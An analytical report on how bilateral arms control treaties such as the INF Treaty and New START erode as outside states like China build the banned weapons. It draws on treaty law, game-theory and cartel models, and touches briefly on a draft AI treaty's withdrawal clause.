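# How bilateral treaties erode when states outside them grow stronger: the INF Treaty, nuclear talks with China and a possible US–China AI agreement

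## What a two-party arms treaty binds, and who stays outside

In a bilateral arms control treaty, two states accept limits on their own weapons, each because the other does too. The best known are those between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles; the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missile; and New START of 2010, which capped long-range nuclear weapons. All three have ended. While they lasted, they bound only Washington and Moscow, so China, which had signed none of them, stayed free to build what the other two had given up. An agreement between the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence would have the same gap, since other countries and private firms also build AI systems.

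### What the two sides promise each other

New START (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) gave each side seven years to come down to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side chose its own mix within those limits. The treaty counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, so the real number of weapons could be somewhat higher than the number counted.

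The INF Treaty required each side to destroy every ground-launched ballistic and cruise missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 km (an "INF-range missile" from here on) and never own one again (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987). The parties had three years to destroy those with ranges above 1,000 km and eighteen months for the rest, and they could not produce or flight-test new ones. The ban covered conventional as well as nuclear missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*).

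The INF Treaty let each side check the other's compliance through up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, 185 in all. Inspectors could also constantly watch the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. These rights lasted thirteen years, but the ban itself had no end date. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates the end of inspections to 2001. After that, the two sides had to rely on satellites and other remote means, and on a joint commission where either could raise a complaint. New START brought inspectors back, to missile, submarine and bomber bases, where they could compare the number of warheads on a missile with the number its owner had declared.

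Almost all of these provisions cover only the two parties. American inspectors could monitor the gate at Votkinsk for years without learning anything about a missile plant in China, and neither treaty gave either side a right to ask about one.

### The third-state rule

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how treaties work, defines a party as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a non-party, or "third State" in the convention's wording. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a non-party "without its consent". *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching article of a later convention that covers treaties with international organisations, calls this rule a fundamental principle of international law. It adds that the drafters argued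 about the rule's consequences and exceptions but hardly about the rule itself.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970, but the Senate has not consented to ratification. According to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), the State Department nevertheless regards many of the convention's provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

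The exceptions are narrow. A non-party takes on a duty if the parties meant to create one for it and it accepts that duty expressly and in writing. This mattered for the INF Treaty, which let each side inspect sites in "basing countries", the allies on whose soil the other side had kept its missiles. Those allies were not parties, so the treaty alone could not oblige them to admit inspectors. A treaty rule can also become custom and bind all states if states in general come to treat it as law, but it is hard to see how that would happen to a ceiling that two powers negotiated at numbers that suit them.

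The parties to a two-party arms treaty can limit their own dealings with other countries, for example by refusing to help them build missiles, but they cannot forbid those countries to build them. New START barred both sides from transferring the weapons it covered to third parties, with an exemption for existing cooperation, such as the American supply of Trident missiles to Britain. In the preamble, the parties look forward to widening the process "to a multilateral approach", but this does not oblige anyone to do so.

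The list of parties can also change. When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States counted twelve successor states on the Soviet side of the INF Treaty. Only six had sites open to inspection, and the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists just four of them (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine) as active participants. All twelve inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, and China could not have become a party that way.

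A treaty normally binds a party across its whole territory, and a government cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to comply. If a company inside a party's borders builds something the treaty bans, the government has to stop it. The treaty restricts neither a country that never signed nor the companies there. In this report, an "outsider" is any state or firm that an agreement does not bind, including a firm beyond the jurisdiction of either party.

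### The withdrawal clause

Parties to arms treaties usually keep the right to withdraw, and one withdrawal ends a treaty that has only two parties. Article XV of the INF Treaty let either side leave if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter" of the treaty had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing side had to give the other six months' notice describing those events, and it remained bound by the treaty during that time. New START had the same clause with three months' notice.

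The waiting period is meant to give the other side time to bargain or prepare, but it does not always work. When the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it was withdrawing from the INF Treaty, it and Russia both suspended their participation the same day, so the six-month wait gave little protection.

Without such a clause, leaving is harder, at least on paper. By default, the Vienna Convention bars a party from withdrawing from a treaty with no exit provision unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the party must give twelve months' notice. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) take a looser view of treaties between two states, which they think the circumstances between the parties can justify leaving. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev were American and Soviet negotiators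 of the NPT, the 1968 treaty that aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Their article also traces the clause's wording to a worry about outsiders.

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Americans and British brought a draft that listed grounds for leaving the treaty, including a nuclear explosion by "a State not a Party to this Treaty". In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, remarks that it could be no secret that the Soviets had reservations about France and the Americans about China. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, called the clause "absolutely essential" and agreed that the Senate might never approve the treaty without it.

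The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not want to single anyone out. Two days later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Harriman offered a narrower ground for withdrawal, any nuclear explosion in the banned environments, which he said could come from "anyone outside the three". Gromyko still refused. He preferred broader language that would cover explosions without mentioning them, and said they would all understand what it referred to. Bunn and Timerbaev add that he wanted to avoid even hinting to China that the negotiators had its future actions in mind. The compromise was the phrase about extraordinary events related to the subject matter, which kept the American condition that the reason must concern the treaty's topic but dropped the American example of a nuclear explosion. The phrase was in the text that Hansard (1963), the record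 of the British Parliament, printed on 25 July.

The NPT's negotiators then reused the clause, adding requirements that the departing state explain its reasons and notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties. *Article IX*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, lists similar clauses in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced. The formula began as a polite way of referring to an outsider's weapons, but that is not enough to claim that the INF negotiators were thinking of China when they copied it 24 years later.

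On its face, the withdrawal clause lets the state that wants to leave decide whether events are extraordinary enough. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a law review note, quotes the scholar Schwelb, who accepted that states interpret the clause for themselves but insisted that they must do it in good faith. Bunn and Timerbaev go further for the NPT. They argue that North Korea's stated grounds for leaving, a US–South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of nuclear inspectors, failed the test because neither was extraordinary or had much to do with the spread of nuclear weapons. They read the notice to the Security Council as an invitation to judge the reasons, but the Council did not block the withdrawal. Under a treaty between two powers, the notice goes only to the other party, which can do little more than object.

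If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, has a draft AI treaty with stricter withdrawal terms. *Article XV* of the draft keeps the 1963 formula almost word for word but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state must also help the treaty's own agency certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves, so a state that could meet this condition would gain little by withdrawing.

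### Breach, withdrawal and expiry

A treaty can end in several ways, and the three that matter most here are termination after a breach, withdrawal and expiry. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a serious ("material") breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may terminate or suspend it. The treaty stays in force unless the injured party acts, and that party may prefer to complain and stay in. Withdrawal does not require wrongdoing by either party. A treaty with a fixed term expires when the term runs out, without any further decision. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Parties can also end a treaty by mutual consent or replace it with a new one.

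In practice, the end of a treaty can involve more than one of these. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty with a cruise missile called the 9M729, which Russia consistently denied. The United States ended the treaty by withdrawing, and the alleged breach was a main reason. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, but that treaty stayed in force. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* dates its expiry to 5 February 2026.

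| Treaty | Subject | Limit for each side | End date | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range ballistic missiles | Two sites with up to 100 interceptors each; one site after a 1974 protocol | 13 June 2002 | US withdrawal after six months' notice |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km | None allowed | 2 August 2019 | US withdrawal after six months' notice, citing a Russian breach |
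| New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear missiles and heavy bombers | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | 5 February 2026 | Expiry, three years after Russia suspended it |

### Erosion

Each of these endings has a date, whereas erosion can go on for years while the treaty is fully in force. In this report, erosion means that a treaty becomes less valuable to its parties because an outsider's capability grows. Unlike breach, it can happen even if no party cheats. Both sides may keep every promise while a country outside the treaty builds the weapon they gave up.

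Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances, but it hardly helps when the change is the growing strength of a state outside the treaty. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. An outsider's growth will usually fail the last test. A state that promised in 1987 to own no INF-range missiles owed exactly the same thing thirty years later, even though the promise had become harder to keep as China built such missiles. It is also difficult to call an outsider's growth unforeseen when the withdrawal clause originated with negotiators who were arguing about that possibility.

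Erosion therefore has to happen through the usual ways a party escapes a treaty's limits. A party can invoke the withdrawal clause and name the outsider's build-up as its extraordinary event. It can also let a fixed-term treaty expire and decline to renew it until the outsider joins. After New START expired, the US official in charge of arms control named the growth of China's nuclear stockpile as one of two priorities for any new diplomacy, and China answered that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Or a party can stay in the treaty and secretly build the banned weapon, since it can then counter the outsider while the other party still observes the limits.

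Erosion may also lead to none of these outcomes. The American negotiators of the 1963 treaty had wanted a way to leave if China tested a nuclear weapon above ground. China did so in 1964, and the United States stayed in the treaty.

It is hard to tell from how a treaty ended whether the growth of outside states eroded it. A government that withdraws has to state its reasons, but it chooses which ones to give, and accusing the other party may serve it better than complaining about an outside country that broke no rule. A government that lets a treaty expire does not have to give a reason.

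## How an outsider's growth makes a two-party limit cost more

Each government in a two-party arms treaty benefits from the other's restraint, and that benefit can stay the same for decades. The disadvantage of its own restraint can still grow, because it depends partly on countries outside the treaty. When one of those countries starts building the banned weapon, a government inside the treaty can't respond by building the same weapon. If the outsider builds enough of them, the government is better off without the treaty.

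### The bargain as an inequality

Call the two parties A and B. A gains an amount *b* from B's restraint. An outsider builds *c* units of the banned weapon, and each unit costs A an amount *v*, because A may not build the same weapon in reply. A can make good a share *s* of that loss with substitutes, meaning permitted weapons that do part of the banned weapon's work, such as missiles launched from ships or aircraft. A is better off inside the treaty as long as

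*b* > (1 − *s*) · *v* · *c*

If A leaves, B is also free to build the banned weapon, so A loses *b*. But A can then build it too and recover whatever loss its substitutes did not cover, which is the right-hand side.

*v* is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm that A could have undone with the banned weapon. If the outsider's missiles would wreck A's air bases whether or not A had similar missiles, that damage does not count toward *v*, since leaving the treaty would not reduce it. The share *s* should also allow for the price of substitutes, since carrying a missile on a destroyer costs more than carrying it on a truck.

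For illustration, let *b* be 100, *v* 0.2 and *c* 2,000, with value in arbitrary units. Without substitutes, A loses 400 to the outsider's 2,000 weapons, four times what it gains from the treaty. A stays in the treaty only if substitutes cover more than three quarters of that loss (*s* above 0.75). If B cheats and this halves A's gain to 50, *s* must be above 0.875.

Cheating and outside growth therefore each do A more harm when the other is present. In the table below, which assumes that substitutes always cover 80 per cent of the loss, A stays in the treaty if B cheats while the outsider is small, or if the outsider is large but B is honest. A leaves if B cheats and the outsider is large.

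| Weapons the outsider builds | A's gain from B's restraint | A's loss after substitutes | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (B complies) | 40 | Stay |
| 1,000 | 50 (B cheats) | 40 | Stay |
| 2,000 | 100 (B complies) | 80 | Stay |
| 2,000 | 50 (B cheats) | 80 | Leave |

In the last row, A could truthfully blame its departure on B's cheating or on the outsider, since it would have tolerated either one alone.

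Most of the argument is about *s*. Analysts can count the outsider's launchers fairly well from satellite images, but how far a missile on a ship replaces one on land is a matter of military judgement, and small differences in that judgement greatly change when someone would want to leave the treaty. With *b* at 100 and *v* at 0.2, someone who puts *s* at 0.7 will want to leave once the outsider has about 1,670 weapons, while someone who puts it at 0.9 will stay until it has 5,000. American analysts disagreed in much the same way over whether air- and sea-launched missiles could make up for what the INF Treaty banned.

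The inequality treats every weapon as equally harmful, although the first hundred missiles that can close a key airfield may matter more than the next thousand. It also reflects only today's balance. A new missile takes years to develop, so a government that expects leaving to become worthwhile in five years may decide to leave now.

### What the outsider does to relations between the parties

A's response to the outsider will often change B's view of the treaty, which the inequality leaves out. If A puts hundreds of missiles on ships to counter the outsider, those ships can also sail towards B. A's substitutes then reduce what B gains from A's restraint, and B may respond with substitutes of its own, which reduces *b* for A. So the substitutes that keep A in the treaty can lead B to leave. Better substitutes make this worse, because a weapon that can nearly replace the banned one against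 the outsider can usually do so against B too.

The outsider may also threaten one party much more than the other. Suppose that in the example substitutes cover 70 per cent of the loss for both parties, that each party gains 100 from the treaty, and that each of the outsider's weapons causes a loss of 0.2 for A but only 0.05 for B. A then loses 120 and wants to leave, while B loses 30 and wants to stay. The parties' combined gain of 200 still exceeds their combined loss of 150, but A can end the treaty alone.

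B could in principle persuade A to stay by making concessions, since it has 70 to spare and A is only 20 short. It might allow A an exemption in the region where the outsider is strong, or accept lower limits on something else. Such deals are difficult between rivals, because B may not mind the outsider causing trouble for A, and any exemption that helps A against the outsider may also make A more dangerous to B.

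### Why the outsider stays out

Attempts to solve the problem by bringing the outsider in tend to fail, and the economist Scott Barrett studied why. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he examined how many states can sustain an agreement that no court can enforce. Such an agreement must meet two conditions. No state can gain by leaving it or staying out, and when a state breaks it, the other members must prefer carrying out the punishment to forgiving the violation and starting again.

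One of his examples has five identical states. Each state that cooperates gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every state, itself included. A state that cooperated alone would lose 1. If all five cooperated, each would net 11, but in the model only two join the agreement. Each member nets 2, and each of the three outsiders gets 6. An outsider that joined would net 5, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating too and both would get nothing.

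Full cooperation always passes Barrett's tests with two states, but it can fail them with three. Suppose, using the same numbers, that three states cooperate until one of them cheats for a while and then returns to the agreement. The other two are supposed to punish it by not cooperating for a period. Each of them gets 3 while they punish the cheat, but would get 5 if they forgave it and resumed cooperation. They would rather forgive, and because the cheat knows this, the threat of punishment does not deter it.

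Barrett also found that more states can sustain an agreement only when there is less to gain from it. If each state that cooperates gives up 149 and provides every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, then 150 states can all hold to the agreement, but each ends up only 1 better off than if none cooperated. He had concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

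For arms treaties, this implies that two powers can reach a deal and that a third will prefer to stay out. If A and B scrap missiles that could also have hit the outsider, the outsider becomes safer without giving anything up, and its own missiles become more valuable because nobody matches them. It then has less reason to join than it had before the treaty existed. A and B could threaten to end the treaty unless it joins, but in Barrett's example they would be bluffing, since each would lose a gain of 2. The threat becomes more believable as the treaty loses value, but by the time it is fully believable, the treaty is worth nothing to at least one of the parties.

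Some of Barrett's assumptions fit arms control badly. His states are identical, whereas outsiders to arms treaties have usually been much weaker than the parties, at least at first. His model is also meant for problems like ozone depletion and climate change, where no country can be excluded from the benefits of what others do. Arms restraint is only partly like that, because a missile that A scraps may have threatened only B. Most importantly here, his outsiders never grow. The members lose the benefit of the outsiders' contributions, but that loss never increases, so the two-member agreement lasts indefinitely. The model explains why a third state stays out of a treaty much better than it explains why the treaty then fails.

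### A cartel with growing competitors

Economists have a model of the oil market in which outsiders grow. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a cartel whose members hold back production to keep the price up. Outside producers, called the "competitive fringe", sell as much as they can at that price. The more they sell, the less OPEC's cuts raise the price.

*OPEC vs US shale* (Behar and Ritz, 2017) shows when a cartel in this position should stop limiting its output. In one example, buyers want 250 units of oil, less one for each dollar of the price. OPEC produces at no cost, and American shale producers need at least 50 dollars a unit. Without shale, OPEC sells 125 units at 125 dollars and earns 15,625. As shale output grows, OPEC does best at first by cutting its own output by half a unit for every unit of shale. When shale output reaches 50 units, OPEC sells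 100 units at 100 dollars and earns 10,000. It could earn the same by selling 200 units at 50 dollars, which would drive shale out of the market. Beyond that point, the second option earns more, so OPEC doubles its output and the price drops at once from 100 to 50.

So the cartel tolerates outsiders for a long time and then stops quite suddenly. Under the treaty inequality, A likewise stays in while its gains shrink, with no visible change until they cross the threshold. Behar and Ritz also found that a less united cartel switches sooner. In their formula, if cohesion is 0.5 instead of 1 (a perfectly disciplined cartel), the switch happens at a shale output of about 38 instead of 50. Poor discipline inside the cartel and growth outside it compound in the same way as B's cheating and the outsider's missiles.

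The oil market behaved roughly like this in 2014. Output from American shale had nearly doubled in two years, and in November OPEC decided not to cut production to support the price, which fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to an average of $50 in 2015. Behar and Ritz offer their model as one rational explanation and do not claim it is the most likely. Demand was also weak, and by November 2016 OPEC had agreed to a modest cut. *A World Equilibrium Model of the Oil Market* (Bornstein, Krusell and Rebelo, 2017) uses a larger model that covers the world economy and gets a milder result. OPEC keeps its market share after shale arrives, but only by producing more, so the price still falls. The arms equivalent would be two parties that keep their lead over an outsider only by building up until the treaty no longer saves them anything.

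The latest departure from OPEC, by the United Arab Emirates on 1 May 2026, is a less clear case. *UAE exit leaves Opec facing more rivals with limited buffers* (The National, 2026) reports that the share of world crude produced by OPEC+, the wider group that includes OPEC's partners, had fallen from about 53 per cent in 2016 to 46 per cent. That is consistent with outside growth. But Varghese (2026), in *How much control does OPEC still have over oil prices*, reports that the Emirates had built up capacity of about 4.85 million barrels a day against a quota baseline of about 3.5 million. The country's own growth meant it gave up more by keeping to the quota, whatever outsiders were doing. Similarly, a party that gets better at making the banned weapon gives up more by not making it, which the inequality also leaves out.

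The analogy with arms control has limits. A cartel can sometimes drive out competitors by lowering the price, but two states that resume building missiles have no similar way to make a third state stop. OPEC's members all want a high price, whereas the parties to an arms treaty restrain themselves because they fear each other. A two-party treaty also ends if either party leaves, while a cartel can lose a member and continue. OPEC's share of world crude in 2025 was 35 per cent with the Emirates and 31 per cent without, according to US Energy Information Administration figures reported in The Tribune's *OPEC's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

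It is also unclear whether restraint encourages outsiders in arms control as it does in oil. OPEC's restraint raises oil prices, which keeps shale producers in business. Restraint by two military powers makes an outsider's missiles more useful, but it also reduces the threat that made the outsider want them.

### Inspection, suspicion and domestic opponents

Arms races are expensive, so two states should both gain from a deal that produces the same balance of power at lower cost. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the rarity of such deals to the problem of inspection. In its model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to find out. A deal holds if the monitored state's reward for complying, weighted by its chance of getting caught, is greater than what it could gain by cheating. Inspections raise the chance of getting caught, but they also reveal military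 secrets that the inspecting state could use in a war. In many cases, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much to be safe.

They test this on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, on arms talks between the world wars and on the Cold War. The INF Treaty is one of their successful cases. In the first round of negotiations, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final deal allowed narrower inspections, and at the one plant monitored in each country, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both sides decided that the risk to their secrets was now small.

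Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection has no military side effects, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This conclusion depends on their model having only two states, although a separate paper by the same two scholars treats the nuclear nonproliferation regime as a kind of collusion among strong states. With two states, each side's weapons are useful only against the other, so neither is less safe if both do without them. With an outsider, one party may want the banned weapon for reasons that have nothing to do with the other. It may then no longer want the treaty, even if perfect inspection proves that the other party is complying.

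The outsider can still enter the model indirectly, by making cheating more tempting. If the banned weapon would help B against the outsider as well as against A, B gains more from building it in secret, and A needs closer inspection to be sure that B has not. The INF Treaty's ban outlasted its inspections, so there were none left to tighten if cheating later became more tempting.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises a more basic objection to the focus on monitoring. Both sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can make it enforceable, and the article doubts that they are today. An outsider's growth can weaken that willingness, because each side will want to keep its options open until it knows how strong the outsider will become.

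The last way an outsider weakens a treaty is through domestic politics. Every arms treaty has opponents at home, who usually complain that the other side cheats. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process and keeps observing agreements long after its adversaries have stopped. Coe and Vaynman think such opposition is powerful mainly because the sides will not accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy their hawks. If that is right, better inspection should weaken the hawks' case, but it does nothing to answer a complaint about an outsider. Opponents can make that complaint without proving a violation, by pointing to a country that is building what their own country may not. The treaty's supporters then have to argue that substitutes are good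 enough, which is harder.

According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can also make agreements between adversaries possible. So an outsider's growth gives opponents of a two-party limit a better argument, but whether they win depends on who is in power when they make it.

### When an outsider's growth does no harm

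The inequality gives several conditions under which a treaty can survive a growing outsider, and not all of them have to hold. The simplest is that the outsider's weapons do not threaten either party. This is rarer than it sounds, because an ally of one party usually worries the other. A treaty can also survive if the outsider threatens a party in a way that the banned weapon would not help counter, because *v* is then small and the party would gain little by leaving.

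The most practical way to protect a two-party limit is to leave each party good substitutes for what it gives up, provided that they do not frighten the other party. The 1963 test ban allowed underground testing, so the United States could keep developing weapons after China's 1964 test, which probably made it easier to stay in the treaty.

A limit above zero is also safer than a total ban. If two powers agree to keep no more than 1,500 warheads each, an outsider with 200 hardly affects them until it starts to catch up. Under a total ban, the outsider's first weapon gives it something that neither party has. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a state limited to none, because a few secret weapons change less.

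The parties may also fear each other so much more than the outsider that *b* far outweighs anything the outsider can do. This can last for decades, but if relations between the parties improve, each has less to fear from the other's weapons, so *b* falls. The outsider can then become the main reason to leave the treaty, even if it has built no new missiles.

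## The INF Treaty and the growth of China's missiles outside it

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, China had several dozen launchers for missiles in the range the treaty banned. By the time the treaty lapsed in August 2019, China probably had more than a thousand such missiles, while the United States had none and Russia claimed to have none. Few outside states have built so many of the weapons that a two-party arms treaty banned for its members.

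### A ban between two powers

The treaty had only two parties because it grew out of a dispute over two countries' missiles. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could reach all of Western Europe. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, NATO decided in December 1979 to negotiate and, if the talks failed, to station 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe. Talks began in 1981. Moscow at first wanted to count British and French nuclear weapons as well, but later dropped the demand.

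The Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles started to arrive in Europe, and returned in 1985. *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*, Pifer's written testimony to Congress (2014), gives two reasons why the Soviets agreed to scrap all the missiles the treaty covered. Their military greatly feared the Pershing II, and Gorbachev decided that his strained economy could not afford a missile race that had only increased the threat to his own country.

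The Soviets proposed a ban that covered only Europe, but Washington insisted on a worldwide one, because crews could drive SS-20s in Asia back west and because Japan and South Korea did not want less protection than Europe. The SS-20 could also reach China, so the treaty removed a threat to China while placing no obligations on it.

By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692. Six countries outside the treaty (Germany, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Bulgaria) also got rid of their INF-range missiles over the next decade or so. These were American Pershing Is and Soviet SS-23s held by allies or former allies. No country outside the treaty that had developed its own INF-range missiles did the same.

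### What the treaty left free

The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 km or above 5,500 km, or interceptors built only to hit objects in the air or in space.

The treaty's definitions of range also let a country test a ballistic missile beyond 5,500 km, count it as intercontinental, and aim it at something much closer. In the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), a new ballistic missile's range is the longest distance to which its owner has tested it, while a cruise missile's range is how far it can fly before it runs out of fuel. Pifer says that in 1986 and 1987 American officials concluded that the Soviets would assign some intercontinental missiles to the SS-20's targets, such as air bases, and that the Reagan administration accepted this.

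Russia's RS-26 missile later raised this question. Russia flew it to 5,800 km in May 2012 and then twice to about 2,000 km with a different payload. Pifer considered it a legal intercontinental missile that counted toward New START's limits. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, was less sure, because a missile flies further with a lighter load and the long test might not have carried a real warhead.

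The treaty also let either side test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from land at any range, as long as the launcher was fixed and used only for tests. This exception became important in the American case against Russia.

### China's missile force from the late 1980s to 2019

In the late 1980s China's INF-range force consisted mostly of the DF-3A, a liquid-fuelled nuclear missile with a range of around 3,000 km. In the early 1990s China began deploying the DF-21, which used solid fuel and was easier to move. It also began deploying two shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads, the DF-11 and DF-15. China fired DF-15s into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

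The shorter-range missiles grew fastest. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military put the number of DF-11s and DF-15s opposite Taiwan at about 350 in 2002 and at 990 to 1,070 by late 2007. China also added a ground-launched cruise missile, the CJ-10, conventional versions of the DF-21, including one meant to hit ships, and the DF-26. China first paraded the DF-26 in 2015, and with a range of up to about 4,000 km it can reach the American bases on Guam. The Pentagon's 2019 report gave these estimates for the whole ground-launched force:

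| Type | Range | Launchers | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 300–1,000 km | 250 | 750–1,500 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,000–3,000 km | 150 | 150–450 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 3,000–5,500 km | 80 | 80–160 |
| Ground-launched cruise | Over 1,500 km | 90 | 270–540 |
| Intercontinental ballistic | Over 5,500 km | 90 | 90 |

The best-known American figures come from Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific. In April 2017 he told Congress that 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles were of a type the treaty banned, according to Fox News' *Adm. Harris*. At other times he put the share at "over 90 percent" and at 95 per cent. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted more than 2,000 missiles.

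These figures are consistent, since Harris gave a share of the force and the commission gave its total size. Both counted missiles, which outnumbered the roughly 660 launchers because one launcher can fire several missiles in turn. The ranges in the table add up to between 1,340 and 2,740 missiles, so a total of 2,000 is near the middle. Removing the 90 intercontinental missiles leaves between 93 and 97 per cent of the force. The share the treaty would have banned was a little lower, because the treaty would have allowed the oldest DF-11s, which flew only about 300 km.

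More than half of the missiles in that total were short-range and built mainly for use against Taiwan. Between 500 and 1,150 could fly more than 1,000 km. That smaller number better describes the threat to American bases further away, and it is still large compared with the zero that the treaty allowed the United States. Ninety to 95 per cent of 2,000 is 1,800 to 1,900 missiles, about as many as the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. However, the Soviet missiles were mostly nuclear, while most of the Chinese ones carried conventional warheads.

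### Russia's complaints about its neighbours

Moscow objected to the treaty's two-party form before Washington did, largely because of geography. Pifer listed ten countries that had deployed or were developing INF-range missiles as of 2012: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Syria. None of the ten could reach the United States with these missiles, but many could reach Russia.

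In 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, raised the possibility of leaving the treaty with his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. Ivanov called the treaty a relic of the Cold War in 2006 and said in February 2007 that it had made Russia much weaker. Soon afterwards President Vladimir Putin proposed that the two countries re-examine it in light of other states' missiles. In *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, Rademaker (2014) adds that Russian officials told him privately that they wanted to leave the treaty. He also points out that Russia helped create the problem, since its missile technology went to Iran and North Korea, and North Korea then helped Pakistan.

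Russia complained about American missile defence policy as well as about states outside the treaty. Some officials pointed to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and in 2007 the chief of the general staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, said that a decision to leave the INF Treaty would depend on American plans for missile defences in Europe. In 2012 his successor ruled out withdrawal. The two-party form remained contentious even after the treaty ended, and *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024) lists it among the treaty's controversial aspects.

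Russia may have been acting on its complaints while it made them. The US Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, said in 2018 that Russia had probably begun secretly developing the 9M729, the cruise missile at the centre of the later dispute, by the mid-2000s. If so, Ivanov was asking Rumsfeld about leaving the treaty around the time his own ministry started to break it. The timing does not prove that Russia built the missile because of its neighbours, and General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed Russia had deployed it to threaten NATO.

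### The 2007 proposal for a global ban

In October 2007 Putin proposed turning the treaty into a global ban. Oneindia (2007) reported that Moscow had been pressing Washington to bring in more countries. The Americans agreed to a joint appeal, which the two governments issued at the UN General Assembly on 25 October.

The United Nations' *Joint United States-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (2007) says that more and more countries are acquiring the missiles the INF Treaty bans, while the treaty limits "only a few States, primarily Russia and the United States". It calls on "all interested countries to discuss the possibility" of giving up these missiles, destroying those they have and ending the associated programmes. It sets no date or venue for talks and includes no incentives for joining or penalties for refusing. In February 2008 Russia presented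 an outline of a wider treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, but the conference never opened negotiations on it.

No country with such missiles gave them up in response. China would have had to destroy more than nine tenths of its ground-launched missiles. The United States and Russia would have destroyed nothing, since they were already supposed to have none of this range, and they would have kept their intercontinental missiles and everything they could launch from ships and aircraft. For Iran and North Korea, missiles of this range were the longest-range weapons they had. Jim Cooper, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, called them "a poor man's ICBM", a cheap substitute for an intercontinental missile. India and Pakistan needed theirs against each other, so neither could easily give them up first.

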